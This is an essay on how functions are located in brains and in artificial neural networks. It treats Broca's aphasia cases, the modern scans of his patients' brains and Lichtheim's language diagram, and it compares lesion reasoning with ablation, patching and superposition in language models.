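# Locating functions in brains and in neural networks: the diagram makers, their critics, and claims that one circuit or neuron holds a capability

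## What it means to locate a function

Functional localisation means assigning an ability, such as speech or vision, to a particular part of the brain. It became a working method of neurology in the nineteenth century, when physicians compared what their patients could no longer do with the damage they found at autopsy. Much of the early evidence came from patients with aphasia, the loss or disturbance of language after brain damage. Researchers now make the same kind of claim about artificial neural networks when they disable or alter a small part of a network, see an ability fail, and conclude that the ability lies in that part. For both brains and networks, the difficulty is working out what the loss of an ability after damage to one part shows about where that ability lies.

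### Gall and Flourens

The physician Franz Joseph Gall, who settled in Paris in 1807, proposed the first full theory of localisation. According to Levelt's *Localism versus holism*, Gall divided the mind into 27 faculties, each with its own organ in the brain. He placed the two language faculties behind the eyes, with a copy of each in both hemispheres. Some of his evidence came from injuries. One officer lost his memory for words after a fencing foil went about three and a half inches into his head and reached the left frontal lobe. But an injury seldom damages the organ of only one faculty, so Gall relied on a different method. He supposed that a strong faculty has a large organ and that a large organ pushes out the skull, so he took casts of gifted people's heads to find the bumps. The shape of the skull turned out not to show how strong a faculty is, but the idea that each faculty has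 its own place in the brain outlived the method.

Pierre Flourens, who had attended Gall's dissections, tested Gall's idea by removing parts of animals' brains. He found that he could cut away much of the cerebral hemispheres, from the front, back, top or side, without destroying an animal's intelligence. As he removed more, intelligence weakened in general, and past a certain point every faculty disappeared together. Flourens concluded that the hemispheres act as a whole. In 1929 the American psychologist Karl Lashley used the term equipotentiality for a similar idea, that any intact part of an area can take over the work of the rest.

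Flourens also localised functions, but to larger parts of the brain. He assigned locomotion to the cerebellum, breathing to the medulla and intelligence to the hemispheres, so he and Gall disagreed about how small the parts are. *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology*, a textbook account from W. W. Norton, describes a pigeon that he kept alive without its cortex and that moved only when someone prodded it. His experiments could not settle the disagreement for language, which his animals did not have, and "intelligence" is a coarse measure. An animal that seems to get duller overall may be losing several separate abilities that nobody tested individually.

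### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that speech is located in a certain fold of the brain may mean that the fold is active during speech, that it is necessary for speech, that it is sufficient for speech, or that it is the only region responsible for speech. These claims need different evidence, and people often make one of them when their evidence supports another.

Activity is the easiest evidence to show, but it is the weakest evidence of what a part does. *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an artificial network that Lehky and Sejnowski trained in 1988 to work out the shape of objects from their shading. Some of its units responded most strongly to edges, yet detecting edges did not appear to be their function. The entry also reports a related complaint by the philosopher Colin Klein that, in a system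 where nearly everything affects everything else, a statistically significant change in activity on a brain scan is poor evidence of what a region does.

A part is necessary if the function fails without it, which a lesion can test. It is sufficient if it can produce the function, or the effect being tested, whatever happens to the parts it is compared with. Neurologists look for sufficiency by electrical stimulation, but this can also mislead. José Delgado thought he had found a centre in a bull's brain that inhibits aggression; Elliot Valenstein argued that the current had activated a pathway controlling movement. A part is the unique locus if it carries out the function and no other part can. Most people take this to be the claim when they read that scientists have found "the" place for something, but no single experiment establishes it.

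If removing a part stops a function, that doesn't show that the part performs the function. *Studying the brain 1. Lesion and stimulation studies*, a set of lecture slides from UC San Diego, gives the example of someone who removes a part from under a car's bonnet, finds that the car no longer reverses, and concludes that the part was the reverse engine. The part may have been a control or a link between the engine and the wheels. The car may not even have a separate reverse engine, since one engine could drive it both forwards and backwards.

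The philosopher Barbara Von Eckardt Klein analysed the neurologist's version of this reasoning in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the neurologist infers from the patient's behaviour which internal operation has failed, then infers from that failure and the site of the damage that a healthy brain performs the operation there. Both steps depend on a theory of how the ability breaks down into operations, and in both the neurologist chooses the best available explanation. She thought the reasoning was sound in form. But a neurologist who considers too few rival explanations will be confident too early.

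### Double dissociation

Damage may impair one task and spare another only because the first is harder. A person with a bad knee may be able to walk normally but not run, and nobody would infer that the knee is specifically for running. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) uses this case to explain why neuropsychologists want a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability 1 but kept ability 2, and another has lost 2 but kept 1. Difficulty alone cannot produce both patterns. In the standard example, given in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, patients with damage to Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, have trouble producing speech, while patients with damage to Wernicke's area, in the temporal lobe, have trouble understanding it.

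A similar early test dates from 1825. Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, a pupil of Gall, argued that patients without speech should have damaged frontal lobes, that patients with damaged frontal lobes should have lost speech, and that damage elsewhere should spare it. He presented 47 cases and later offered 500 francs for a counterexample. Levelt, following the historian Harry Whitaker, sees the principle of double dissociation in this argument. That slightly overstates the similarity, because Bouillaud compared the effects of damage to two regions on one ability, and the modern test also requires a second ability.

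A double dissociation may not prove that two separate mechanisms exist. David Plaut showed in 1995 that damage to a small artificial network could produce a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, although the network had no separate compartment for either. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Commentary on Thomas* that Plaut's concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on one set of connections, while the abstract words relied more on another. Both sets served both kinds of word.

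Malharin and colleagues repeated the exercise in a simpler design. They trained ten networks to turn the spelling of 80 words into patterns of 113 features of meaning, copied each network ten times, and randomly deleted between 10 and 80 percent of the connections from spelling to meaning. Most of these hundred simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones, so damage in one place had produced both deficits. These are differences of degree, and random variation among a hundred damaged networks will produce some of each. The inference is still weak, though, because neuropsychologists have often relied on one patient of each kind. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not reliable as a general principle, and that each case must be judged alongside other evidence. That seems right, although a double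 dissociation does exclude the bad-knee explanation.

### Jackson's distinction

Paul Broca examined the brains of patients who had lost articulate speech and placed that ability in the third frontal convolution, a fold low in the frontal lobe. By January 1874, the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson had agreed, in *On the Nature of the Duality of the Brain*, that the back of this fold, on the left, was the part most often damaged. But he declined to place speech there, because to "locate the damage which destroys speech" and to locate speech "are two different ..."

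Jackson's argument concerned the two halves of the brain. Patients with extensive damage on the right could speak perfectly well, while patients with damage in a certain region on the left could not speak at all. These cases ruled out two views that, he noted, a physician might have held before Broca: that speech needs both halves, or that either half will do. Yet the speechless patients had not lost words. They understood when told that gold is yellow, and one might still swear when vexed, but they could no longer put words together into a proposition. Jackson inferred that the right half also holds processes for words and uses them automatically, while the left half leads in voluntary speech.

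He located speech in the left half of the brain, so he did not oppose localisation. He objected to inferring that a function occupies a small area because the damage that disrupts it is small. But his own reasoning had a similar weakness. The left half of a speechless patient's brain was only partly damaged, so the surviving understanding might have come from healthy tissue there. In the same year, Carl Wernicke published evidence for a speech centre in the left temporal lobe.

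### A system with three parts

A made-up system shows how far removals can take an investigator. Parts A and B can each produce the answer to some question. Both need a supply from part C, which computes nothing of the answer. In symbols:

answer = C and (A or B)

| Removed | Answer | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Unique locus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | survives | A is not | B is, given C | A is not |
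| B | survives | B is not | A is, given C | B is not |
| A and B | fails | one of the pair is needed | C alone is not | undecided |
| C | fails | C is | A and B without C are not | undecided |

None of the removals bears on activity. A recording would probably show all three parts busy.

An investigator who removes parts one at a time will wrongly report that A and B do nothing and that C computes the answer. Removing A and B together corrects the first error by showing that they matter. Removals cannot settle the two entries marked "undecided", because every removal would give exactly the same result if C computed the answer and A and B were interchangeable power supplies. Removals show which parts the answer depends on, and in what combination, but they cannot distinguish the part that computes the answer from a part that keeps it running. That requires a test that changes what a part is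 carrying while leaving the part in place. Such tests are routine in artificial networks, but neurologists have had few of them.

### The parts of a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The usual design, the transformer, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. The MLP block consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce a number called its activation. Training fixes the weights, but the activations change with every input. Heads and MLP blocks add their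 output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to compute a score for every possible next token.

A circuit is a set of components and connections in a neural network that, according to some researcher, carries out a particular behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a very small hypothetical circuit, much tidier than real ones, that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize".

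### Ablation and patching

In ablation, the counterpart of a lesion, the researcher disables a component and runs the model again. Zero ablation sets the component's activity to zero. This is crude, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a neuron's activity is normally around 5, the model may fail simply because zero is an unusual value. Mean ablation replaces the activity with its average over many inputs, which removes whatever was particular to the present one. Resampling ablation replaces it with the component's activity on another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the main argument for resampling, that zeros and averages both push the network too far from any state it could actually reach.

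Resampling is a form of patching, in which the researcher copies activity from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompts "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component with its saved value, and repeats this for every component of interest. If the score for "Rome" falls and the score for "Paris" rises, the component carries information about the landmark. The findings depend on the prompts. If the saved activations came from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence instead, the same procedure would pick out the components that register the language.

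Noising copies activity from an altered prompt into the normal run to test whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising copies normal activity into the altered run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it. These two forms of patching often give different results. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because its normal activity already contains the result of everything upstream. Restoring a late component can bring back a behaviour that a long chain of earlier ones produced, so a successful restoration is weak evidence that the function is located only there.

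Suppose that, in the system of A, B and C, the altered prompt leaves A and B silent while C supplies what it usually does. Zero ablation of C removes the answer, but noising C has no effect because its activity is the same in both runs. Noising A alone or B alone has no effect either, so noising the parts one at a time identifies none of them. Denoising identifies both A and B. Swapping activity also shows that C doesn't compute the answer, which the removals left undecided. If C did compute it, its activity would have differed between the two prompts, and swapping it would have changed the result.

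Alternatives like A and B, which engineers call an OR gate, occur in real models. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted connections in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, by their response to noising and denoising. Cutting one input did about as much harm as cutting two where a component needed all of its inputs, but had little effect where any one input would do. This result is partly built in, because the sorting already used the effects of noising. The interchangeable connections also almost always came from components with the same job, which is stronger evidence. Models can also compensate for an ablated part within the same run, which researchers call self-repair, and this hides necessary work in a similar way.

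Redundancy also makes the tests that researchers apply to a finished circuit less reliable. In two tests that Chen and colleagues describe, a circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour by itself, and complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. In the three-part system, A and C together pass both tests even though they leave out B. A stricter test of completeness detects the omission by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the whole model. Without A, the circuit fails but the model still produces the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore asks for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on examples that the researchers had set aside.

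### Superposition

Locating a function in a part of a system assumes that the system has been divided into the right parts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doubt that neurons, attention heads or layers are the right parts of a neural network. Single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated features of the input, and some features seem to spread over several layers. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having many features share the same neurons. This works as long as few features are present at once.

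Two neurons can represent three features, for example with the activation patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. We read a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adding the two products, and counting anything negative as zero. When one feature is present, its own reading is 1 and the others are 0. When two are present, both readings fall to 0.5 because the features share neurons.

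Ablating the first neuron, by setting it to zero, eliminates the first feature, while the second still reads about 0.75. Ablating the second neuron instead leaves the first feature unchanged, but the second drops to 0.25 and gives the same readings as the third. An investigator would record a double dissociation and might well assign the first feature to the first neuron and the second feature to the second. Yet the first neuron carries part of all three features, and the second neuron carries as much of the third feature as of the second.

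## Broca's two patients and the later scans of their brains

Broca came to the question of speech through a debate in early 1861 at the Anthropological Society of Paris, which he had helped found in 1859, about whether people with larger brains are more intelligent. The anatomist Louis Pierre Gratiolet thought they were not, and agreed with Flourens that the brain works as a whole. Ernest Auburtin, a physician and Bouillaud's son-in-law, objected that damage to the frontal lobes can abolish speech while leaving movement and sensation intact. Lorch (2011), in *Re-examining Paul Broca's initial presentation of M. Leborgne*, went through the society's proceedings for those months and found that speech was a side issue in them. Broca wrote the proceedings as the society's secretary, so they may favour his view of the debate.

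Auburtin insisted that anyone who had lost speech but kept their intelligence must have frontal damage. He accepted that people with damaged frontal lobes might still speak, since the damage might have missed the part needed for speech. He also had more direct evidence from a man who had shot himself in the forehead and exposed his brain. Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015), in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, recount that when Auburtin pressed lightly on the frontal lobe with a blade, the man stopped in the middle of a word, and that his speech came back when the pressure ended. On 4 April Auburtin promised to give up the theory if the autopsy of a particular speechless patient, who was still alive, failed to show mainly frontal damage.

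### Leborgne

A week later Louis Victor Leborgne, a dying man with a gangrenous leg, arrived on Broca's surgical ward at the Bicêtre hospital. He had made hat forms until he lost his speech at 30, and he had lived at Bicêtre for the 21 years since. He answered every question with "tan, tan" and a gesture, and when people did not understand him he lost his temper and swore. Broca tested him as far as he decently could. Leborgne could tell the time from a watch, and he showed how many years he had been in the hospital by opening his hand four times and then raising one finger. He also falsely claimed to have children. For the first ten years he had apparently lost only his speech. Then he gradually lost the use of his right arm and right leg, and he spent his last seven years in bed. Broca called the condition aphemia, meaning the loss of articulate speech in someone who still has the intelligence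 and working muscles needed to speak.

Broca decided to assume that Auburtin's theory was true, because that was the best way to test it. He invited Auburtin to examine the patient, and Auburtin declared without hesitation that the illness had begun in a frontal lobe. The paralysis was on the patient's right side, which suggested damage to the left half of the brain. Broca therefore predicted that the damage had started in the left frontal lobe and spread to the corpus striatum, a mass of grey matter deep in the hemisphere, which he took to be the nearest part of the brain that controlled movement.

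Leborgne died on 17 April, and the autopsy confirmed the prediction, but the damage was extensive. A cavity the size of a hen's egg lay along the Sylvian fissure, the groove between the frontal and temporal lobes. The disease had destroyed the back half of the second and third frontal convolutions, the lower part of the convolution behind them, the top fold of the temporal lobe, part of the corpus striatum, and the whole insula, an area of cortex hidden at the bottom of the fissure. The brain weighed 987 grams, almost 400 grams less than the average for men of his age.

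To choose among so many damaged parts, Broca tried to work out which the disease had reached first. The softening had spread slowly, so the missing parts must have been diseased before those that were only soft. About three quarters of the cavity lay in the frontal lobe, and the softening around it extended furthest there, so the disease had begun in that lobe. The third frontal convolution accounted for about half of all the missing tissue, while the second still had an unbroken inner layer, so the disease had probably begun in the third.

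Broca then matched the order in which the damage had spread to Leborgne's history. He believed that the convolutions do not control movement, so the paralysis must have begun when the softening reached the corpus striatum. He concluded that the damage was still confined to the frontal lobe during the ten years when Leborgne had lost only speech.

Some of this reasoning was wrong, and some relied on an uncertain assumption. One of the convolutions does control movement, and Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues think that damage to it, or to the fibres descending from it, may account for the paralysis. The most damaged spot is the oldest only if the disease spreads outwards at a fairly even rate. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues attribute the damage to a stroke and describe the loss of speech as sudden, although Broca could not find out whether it was. A stroke can kill much of the area supplied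 by one artery at about the same time. O'Sullivan, Brownsett and Copland (2019), in *Language and language disorders*, explain that a single branch supplies the lower and outer part of the left frontal lobe, including Broca's area, and that the symptoms of aphasia cluster mostly because of the layout of the arteries. If Leborgne had a stroke at 30, much of the cavity may date from that day, and its most damaged part would not show which part had mattered for speech. The stroke alone would not explain the later paralysis, which would require further damage.

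Broca thought it extremely probable that articulate speech depends on the frontal lobes, but only possible that it depends on the second or third convolution. He wanted to deposit the brain whole in the Dupuytren museum, so he did not slice it. Through an opening into the interior, which had widened as he removed the membranes, he could see that the corpus striatum had softened, but he could not tell how far the deep damage went.

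Broca presented the brain to the society on 18 April. Gratiolet spoke next, returned to the subject of brain volume and did not mention the case.

### Lelong

The second patient reached Broca's ward in October 1861 with a broken hip. *Mémoires d'anthropologie*, a volume of Broca's collected papers, describes him as an 84-year-old former navvy named Lelong who had collapsed on a staircase eighteen months earlier and could now say only five words. He used "oui" and "non" correctly. He said "tois", for *trois*, for every number, and showed the number he meant with his fingers. When asked his age, he raised eight fingers and then four. He gave his name as "Lelo" and used "toujours" for everything else. When asked about his trade, he said "toujours" and mimed a man digging with a shovel.

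Broca doubted he would find the same damage in Lelong's brain, because Lelong's speech was so unlike Leborgne's. Lelong died twelve days after his fall. An old haemorrhage had left a sunken patch about the size of a one-franc coin on his left frontal lobe. The damage cut completely through the third frontal convolution, where about 15 millimetres of tissue was missing, and made a deep notch in the second. The rest of the hemisphere looked healthy to Broca, apart from a slight softness near the corpus striatum that he considered unrelated.

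Lelong's autopsy gave much better evidence than Leborgne's, because nobody had to reconstruct where the disease had begun. Lelong had one symptom and, as far as Broca could see, one lesion. Broca thought it beyond dispute that the lesion had caused the symptom. He also admitted that he was astonished, almost stupefied, to find the damage in exactly the place where he thought Leborgne's had started.

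### From "indispensable" to "seat"

Levelt argues that Broca did not discover a speech region in 1861 and was not even interested in one. He cites Broca's remark, in the paper on Lelong, that the identical position of the two lesions was probably "pure coincidence". But a page earlier Broca had written that an intact third frontal convolution, and perhaps an intact second, "seems indispensable" for articulate speech. He attributed to coincidence only that the damage fell on the same spot within the convolution. Phrenologists could have used such a match to argue for organs under fixed points of the skull, and other authors had reported damage much nearer the front. Broca could reconcile those reports with his own only if the unit was the whole convolution. Levelt is right, though, that Broca took up the case to test the principle of localisation, using speech as the means.

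By April 1863 Broca had eight cases with damage in the back third of the third frontal convolution, which he thought enough for a strong presumption. All eight lesions were on the left. "I dare not draw a conclusion from this," he wrote. Levelt takes the sentence to cover the whole localisation, but it directly follows the remark about the left side and probably refers only to that. The two halves of the brain look alike, and Broca said that giving them different functions would overturn physiology. He was bolder about the convolution, which he called the seat of the faculty in a summary of his work from the same month. He proposed that it might be named the convolution of language if later cases agreed.

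Two of the eight at first looked like counterexamples. The neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot presented a speechless patient's brain with damage in the parietal lobe, behind the frontal lobe. Broca admitted to being disconcerted, then removed the membranes and found that the softening ran forward into the third frontal convolution. At another hospital he was shown a second brain with parietal damage. He predicted a hidden lesion in the same convolution as he pushed his scalpel into it, and he found one. These were real predictions and they succeeded, but both brains also had parietal damage, and Broca was searching one convolution harder than the others.

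Later that year Broca had about fifteen autopsies and one exception, again from Charcot. In the exception, the third frontal convolution was practically healthy but the parietal convolution behind it was destroyed. Broca accepted the case, with some reservations about the diagnosis, and wondered whether the seat of speech might extend backwards. He said he would be satisfied with one exception for every twelve or fifteen favourable cases. He also thought it fair to hold contrary cases to a stricter standard than favourable ones, because earlier observations supported the favourable ones.

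That rule is reasonable only if the favourable cases are sound, and Anne Perchaud's shows how one could be unsound. Perchaud, aged 81, spent her last week on Broca's ward crying out and muttering, which Broca attributed to dementia. After the autopsy revealed a large lesion at the back of the left frontal convolutions, an intern recalled that she had never answered questions. Broca then interviewed the staff and her neighbours and diagnosed aphemia. Because the lesion had prompted the diagnosis, her case could not be independent evidence that such lesions accompany aphemia. She had also spoken more than Lelong despite far greater damage, and Broca acknowledged that the severity of speech loss did not consistently match the extent of damage in the convolution.

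Broca's reasoning about the left side was better. A physician named Parrot had a patient who spoke normally although the third frontal convolution and the insula had wasted away on the right. A colleague called this a serious objection. Broca replied that it was the beginning of the check he had been asking for, because if damage on the left abolishes speech and the same damage on the right does not, speech depends on the left. He knew of at least 25 people with aphemia and left-sided damage, and of none with aphemia and right-sided damage. Some of the 25 were still alive and had been diagnosed from paralysis on the right side of the body.

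According to Paris Descartes University's *Paul Broca*, Broca told the Surgical Society in February 1864 that the back of the frontal convolution was the "almost exclusive site" of the lesions in aphemia. In June 1865 he published his conclusion that true aphemia goes with lesions of the third frontal convolution, and that these lesions have a "singular predilection" for the left hemisphere. Textbooks often date this conclusion to 1861.

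### The Dax papers

Seven weeks earlier, a medical journal had printed two papers by a father and son from the south of France. According to Levelt, Marc Dax had noticed that his patients who could not speak were usually paralysed on the right, and had described this in an unpublished 1836 paper. His son Gustave added more cases, bringing the total to 370 patients with paralysis on one side, and sent both papers to the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medicine in March 1863. The Academy of Sciences never replied, and the Academy of Medicine took almost two years to respond, when the chairman of its committee dismissed the work as phrenology.

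Levelt thinks the appearance of the Dax papers pushed Broca into claiming the discovery. He gives the Daxes priority for placing speech on the left and credits Broca with narrowing the region down to the foot of the third convolution. Levelt has a good case for the Daxes' priority if the 1836 manuscript is correctly dated, although Broca searched for an earlier publication and found none. The suggestion that Broca needed the Daxes to prompt him is weaker, because by Broca's own account he had pointed out the preference for the left to the Society of Biology on 17 January 1863, about two months before Gustave Dax sent in the papers.

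According to Lorch, a British and an American reviewer each assessed the published cases in 1870, and neither found the evidence for the claim convincing. But a few years later, the British neurologist David Ferrier wrote that thousands of cases had confirmed it.

### The scans

Broca had left the brains whole, so later investigators could scan them. A CT scan of Leborgne's brain in the late 1970s showed damage to the entire insula and the basal ganglia, the group of deep structures that includes the corpus striatum. An MRI scan in 1994 showed the deep damage more clearly. Nobody had scanned Lelong's brain until Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues scanned both brains for *Paul Broca's historic cases* (2007). They used a 1.5-tesla MRI scanner with settings adapted to tissue that had spent more than a century in preserving fluid. Two neuroanatomists independently identified the main grooves of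 the cortex.

| | Leborgne | Lelong |
|---|---|---|
| Third frontal convolution | worst in the middle third, less severe in the back third | a small lesion near the back end |
| Insula | destroyed | shrunken, no lesion |
| Basal ganglia | extensive damage | no lesion |
| Superior longitudinal fasciculus | destroyed along its whole length | small, distinct lesions |
| Elsewhere on the left | parietal and temporal damage; hemisphere up to 50 percent narrower than the right | severe shrinkage; abnormal fibres in the temporal lobe, perhaps from small strokes |

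The superior longitudinal fasciculus is a long bundle of nerve fibres that connects the front of the hemisphere with regions further back. Besides the third frontal convolution, it is the one important structure that was damaged in both men. This changes little for Leborgne, because Broca knew that his lesion went deep. It matters more for Lelong, whose case was useful as evidence because he seemed to have only one lesion. He had at least one more, where Broca could not have seen it without cutting into the brain.

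Broca reported that Lelong lived at Bicêtre because of senile debility, and that his limbs had become too weak for work but he had kept all his intelligence. This does not support another claim by Dronkers and colleagues, that Lelong lived there because of dementia, which would make his case weak evidence for a pure loss of speech.

The scans also show that neither lesion matches Broca's area as it is drawn today. Neurologists now usually define the area as two neighbouring parts of the third frontal convolution, the pars opercularis at the back and the pars triangularis in front of it. Lelong's lesion took only the back half of the pars opercularis. Leborgne's damage was worst further forward, in a stretch that Dronkers and colleagues place in front of today's Broca's area. Both lesions fall within the broad region that Broca described, so he was not mistaken about the convolution. But the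 exact match that had astonished him looks doubtful, because by his own rule that the worst spot is the oldest, Leborgne's disease would have started some way in front of Lelong's lesion.

Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues used the 2007 images of Leborgne's brain to estimate which connections he had lost. Software marked a point as damaged if it was more likely than not to be abnormal. They then fitted the lesion to an atlas of 22 fibre tracts, built from scans of 129 healthy adults. These scans trace fibres by the way water moves along them. The lesion barely affected the tracts on the right. On the left, it covered 77 percent of the lowest branch of the superior longitudinal fasciculus and 60 percent of the long segment of the arcuate fasciculus, which runs between Wernicke's and Broca's areas. It also covered 55 percent of the left frontal aslant tract, which joins Broca's area to a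 region that helps to start movements.

They conclude that damage to these three tracts explains Leborgne's poor speech. This is plausible, but the percentages don't prove it. The lesion also covered about half or more of several left-sided tracts that they do not connect with language, including 46 percent of the one that carries movement commands to the spinal cord. They relied on other studies of the tracts to decide which losses mattered for speech. Fitting a shrunken, damaged brain to healthy ones can also introduce errors, and their figures are lower than the complete destruction that Dronkers and colleagues saw in the images.

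### Damage confined to Broca's area

The two brains cannot show what happens when Broca's area alone is damaged, because neither man had that injury. Dronkers and colleagues therefore rely on studies of other patients. Penfield and Roberts reported in 1959 that people with a fresh lesion restricted to the area tend to be mute or to speak with distortions for a few weeks, and then usually recover quickly. Mohr and colleagues found in 1978 that such a lesion does not cause a severe and lasting loss of speech. Lasting Broca's aphasia comes from larger lesions that damage the surrounding frontal cortex, the fibres beneath it, the insula and the basal ganglia, and may spare Broca's area itself. Pierre Marie had made a similar argument in 1906.

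Dronkers and colleagues infer that the area does contribute to speech, probably by helping to control the muscles late in the process, and that Lelong and Leborgne would have had milder speech problems if they had lost only this area. The recovery has two possible explanations. The area may never have been strictly necessary, and the first weeks of silence may have come from a temporary disturbance of the tissue around it. Or it may have been necessary until other regions took over its function. Lorch notes that Broca himself thought the right hemisphere might contribute to recovery. Under either explanation, the loss of this area alone does not explain why Lelong had only five words for eighteen months or why Leborgne said little but "tan" for 21 years.

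Locating speech in the fibres under the convolution, instead of in the convolution itself, would be a mistake. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that some patients can still repeat what they hear although their arcuate fasciculus appears to be completely cut, and that the effects of damage to this tract depend on where along it the damage falls. Dronkers and colleagues write that language depends on large networks of regions and fibres. They still call Broca's finding a "phenomenal discovery", because nothing in the neurology of his time gave him reason to look elsewhere. *Broca's aphasiacs* (2009) describes the imaging as a partial vindication of Broca. That seems fair for the lobe and the side of the brain, but too generous for the idea that speech resides only in the convolution.

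### Necessity, and no more

Of the four claims that people make when they locate a function, the two cases bear only on necessity. They support the claim that something in the tissue the two men had lost was necessary for their speech. In Lelong that might have been the convolution, the fibres, or both, and an investigator can't tell which, just as someone who removed parts A and B of the three-part system at the same time couldn't tell which was needed. Neither case shows that the convolution is sufficient for speech, or that no other part can produce it. A dead brain gives no evidence of activity, although scans of living people regularly show Broca's area active while they articulate words.

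When Broca called the convolution "indispensable" in November 1861, he was making a claim of this kind, though about the convolution alone. Calling it the "seat" of speech is a stronger claim. He had said in the paper on Leborgne that if the lesions that abolish speech always occupy one convolution, that convolution is the seat of speech. Jackson refused to make this inference, and a longer series of similar cases could not have justified it. Broca noted in 1863 that the lesions in his series, with the one exception, always went very deep into the back third of the convolution, and damage that deep may well have reached the fibres underneath each time.

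## Lichtheim's diagram of the language centres

Broca had linked one ability to one convolution of the brain. In an 1874 monograph, Carl Wernicke proposed that speech depends on two centres and the fibres between them. He later reprinted the monograph in *Gesammelte Aufsätze und kritische Referate zur Pathologie des Nervensystems*. In *On Aphasia* (1885), the physician Ludwig Lichtheim added a centre for concepts and derived seven kinds of aphasia from the resulting diagram. Dozens of similar diagrams appeared in these years. The English neurologist Henry Head later derided their creators as "diagram makers", and the American neurologist Norman Geschwind revived their approach in the 1960s.

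### Wernicke's two centres

Wernicke thought that only the simplest functions, such as seeing, smelling, or feeling with the little finger, have places in the cortex. He rejected both Flourens's view that the hemispheres are undivided and the phrenologists' view that faculties such as magnanimity and the love of children have their own organs. In his account, each perception leaves a memory image, and the fibres between these images produce concepts, thought and consciousness. The Viennese anatomist Theodor Meynert had estimated that the cortex has about 600 million cells, which Wernicke thought left plenty of room to store the images one by one.

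Wernicke thought that speech needs two stores. He put the images of the sounds of words in the first temporal convolution, where he believed the nerve of hearing ends, and the images of speech movements in a region of the frontal lobe that includes Broca's convolution. In his account, fibres running through the insula connect the two. He argued that this connection is important because children learn to talk by copying what they hear. As evidence, he noted that children born deaf stay mute, while those born blind do not. If speech grew out of concepts, he reasoned, the blind children should be more likely to stay mute, because sight contributes most to our concepts of things.

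Damage to the frontal store produces the loss of speech that Broca had described. A patient with damage to the temporal store hears speech but does not understand it, and talks freely while mixing up words, an error called paraphasia. Few physicians had recognised this condition, and Wernicke had seen experienced doctors wrongly conclude that such patients were confused.

Wernicke had little evidence for the temporal centre. According to Blanken (1994), he dismissed the existing descriptions of aphasic patients as "doubtful material" and relied on cases that he had documented himself. In two of these, an autopsy found the damage in the expected place. In *Aphasia*, a review of a later lecture by Wernicke, the psychiatrist Adolf Meyer (1905) reports that the theory came first and that Wernicke called the two autopsies a "happy coincidence". Meyer saw this as a good example of how a theory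 can sharpen an observer's attention. Like Broca's first two cases, the two autopsies are evidence only about whether the region is necessary. They do not show that it stores the sounds of words.

### Building the diagram

Lichtheim called the centre for word sounds A and the centre for speech movements M. One link brings sounds from the ear to A, another joins A to M, and a third runs from M to the muscles of speech. This is Wernicke's scheme, and it is enough to explain how somebody repeats a word. But people also understand what they hear, and they speak without hearing anything first. Lichtheim therefore added B, the part "where concepts are elaborated", in a phrase that *Lecturer's Précis* quotes from his paper. A link from A to B allows understanding, and a link from B to M allows a person to put a thought into words. With B drawn at the top as a roof, the figure became known as Lichtheim's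 house. It contains three routes:

understanding: ear → A → B

repeating: ear → A → M → mouth

speaking unprompted: B → M → mouth

Unlike A and M, B was not supposed to be a place in the brain. In *Recent Works on Aphasia*, his review of Lichtheim's paper, Wernicke used the concept of a bell to explain B. The concept consists of memories of how a bell sounds, looks and feels, and of the finger and eye movements used to explore it. These memories lie in different parts of the cortex, and arousing one arouses the rest. Wernicke reduced all this to a single point "for the sake of simplicity". Sigmund Freud, then a neurologist, noted in his critical study *On Aphasia* (1891) that this is why the list of aphasias includes none from damage to B. Gage and Hickok (2005) think later readers have often misunderstood Wernicke's model, in which knowledge of things is spread widely and fibres bind it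 together.

### The seven aphasias

Apart from B, the diagram has two centres and five links, and damage to each should cause a different aphasia. Wernicke called an aphasia cortical if the damage destroyed a centre, subcortical if it cut the centre's link with the ear or the mouth, and transcortical if it cut the centre's link with B.

| Part destroyed or cut | Name | Understanding | Repeating | Speaking unprompted |
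|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cortical sensory | lost | lost | fluent, with wrong words |
| ear to A | subcortical sensory | lost | lost | spared |
| A to B | transcortical sensory | lost | spared | fluent, with wrong words |
| M | cortical motor | spared | lost | lost |
| M to mouth | subcortical motor | spared | lost | lost |
| B to M | transcortical motor | spared | spared | lost |
| A to M | conduction | spared | lost | fluent, with wrong words |

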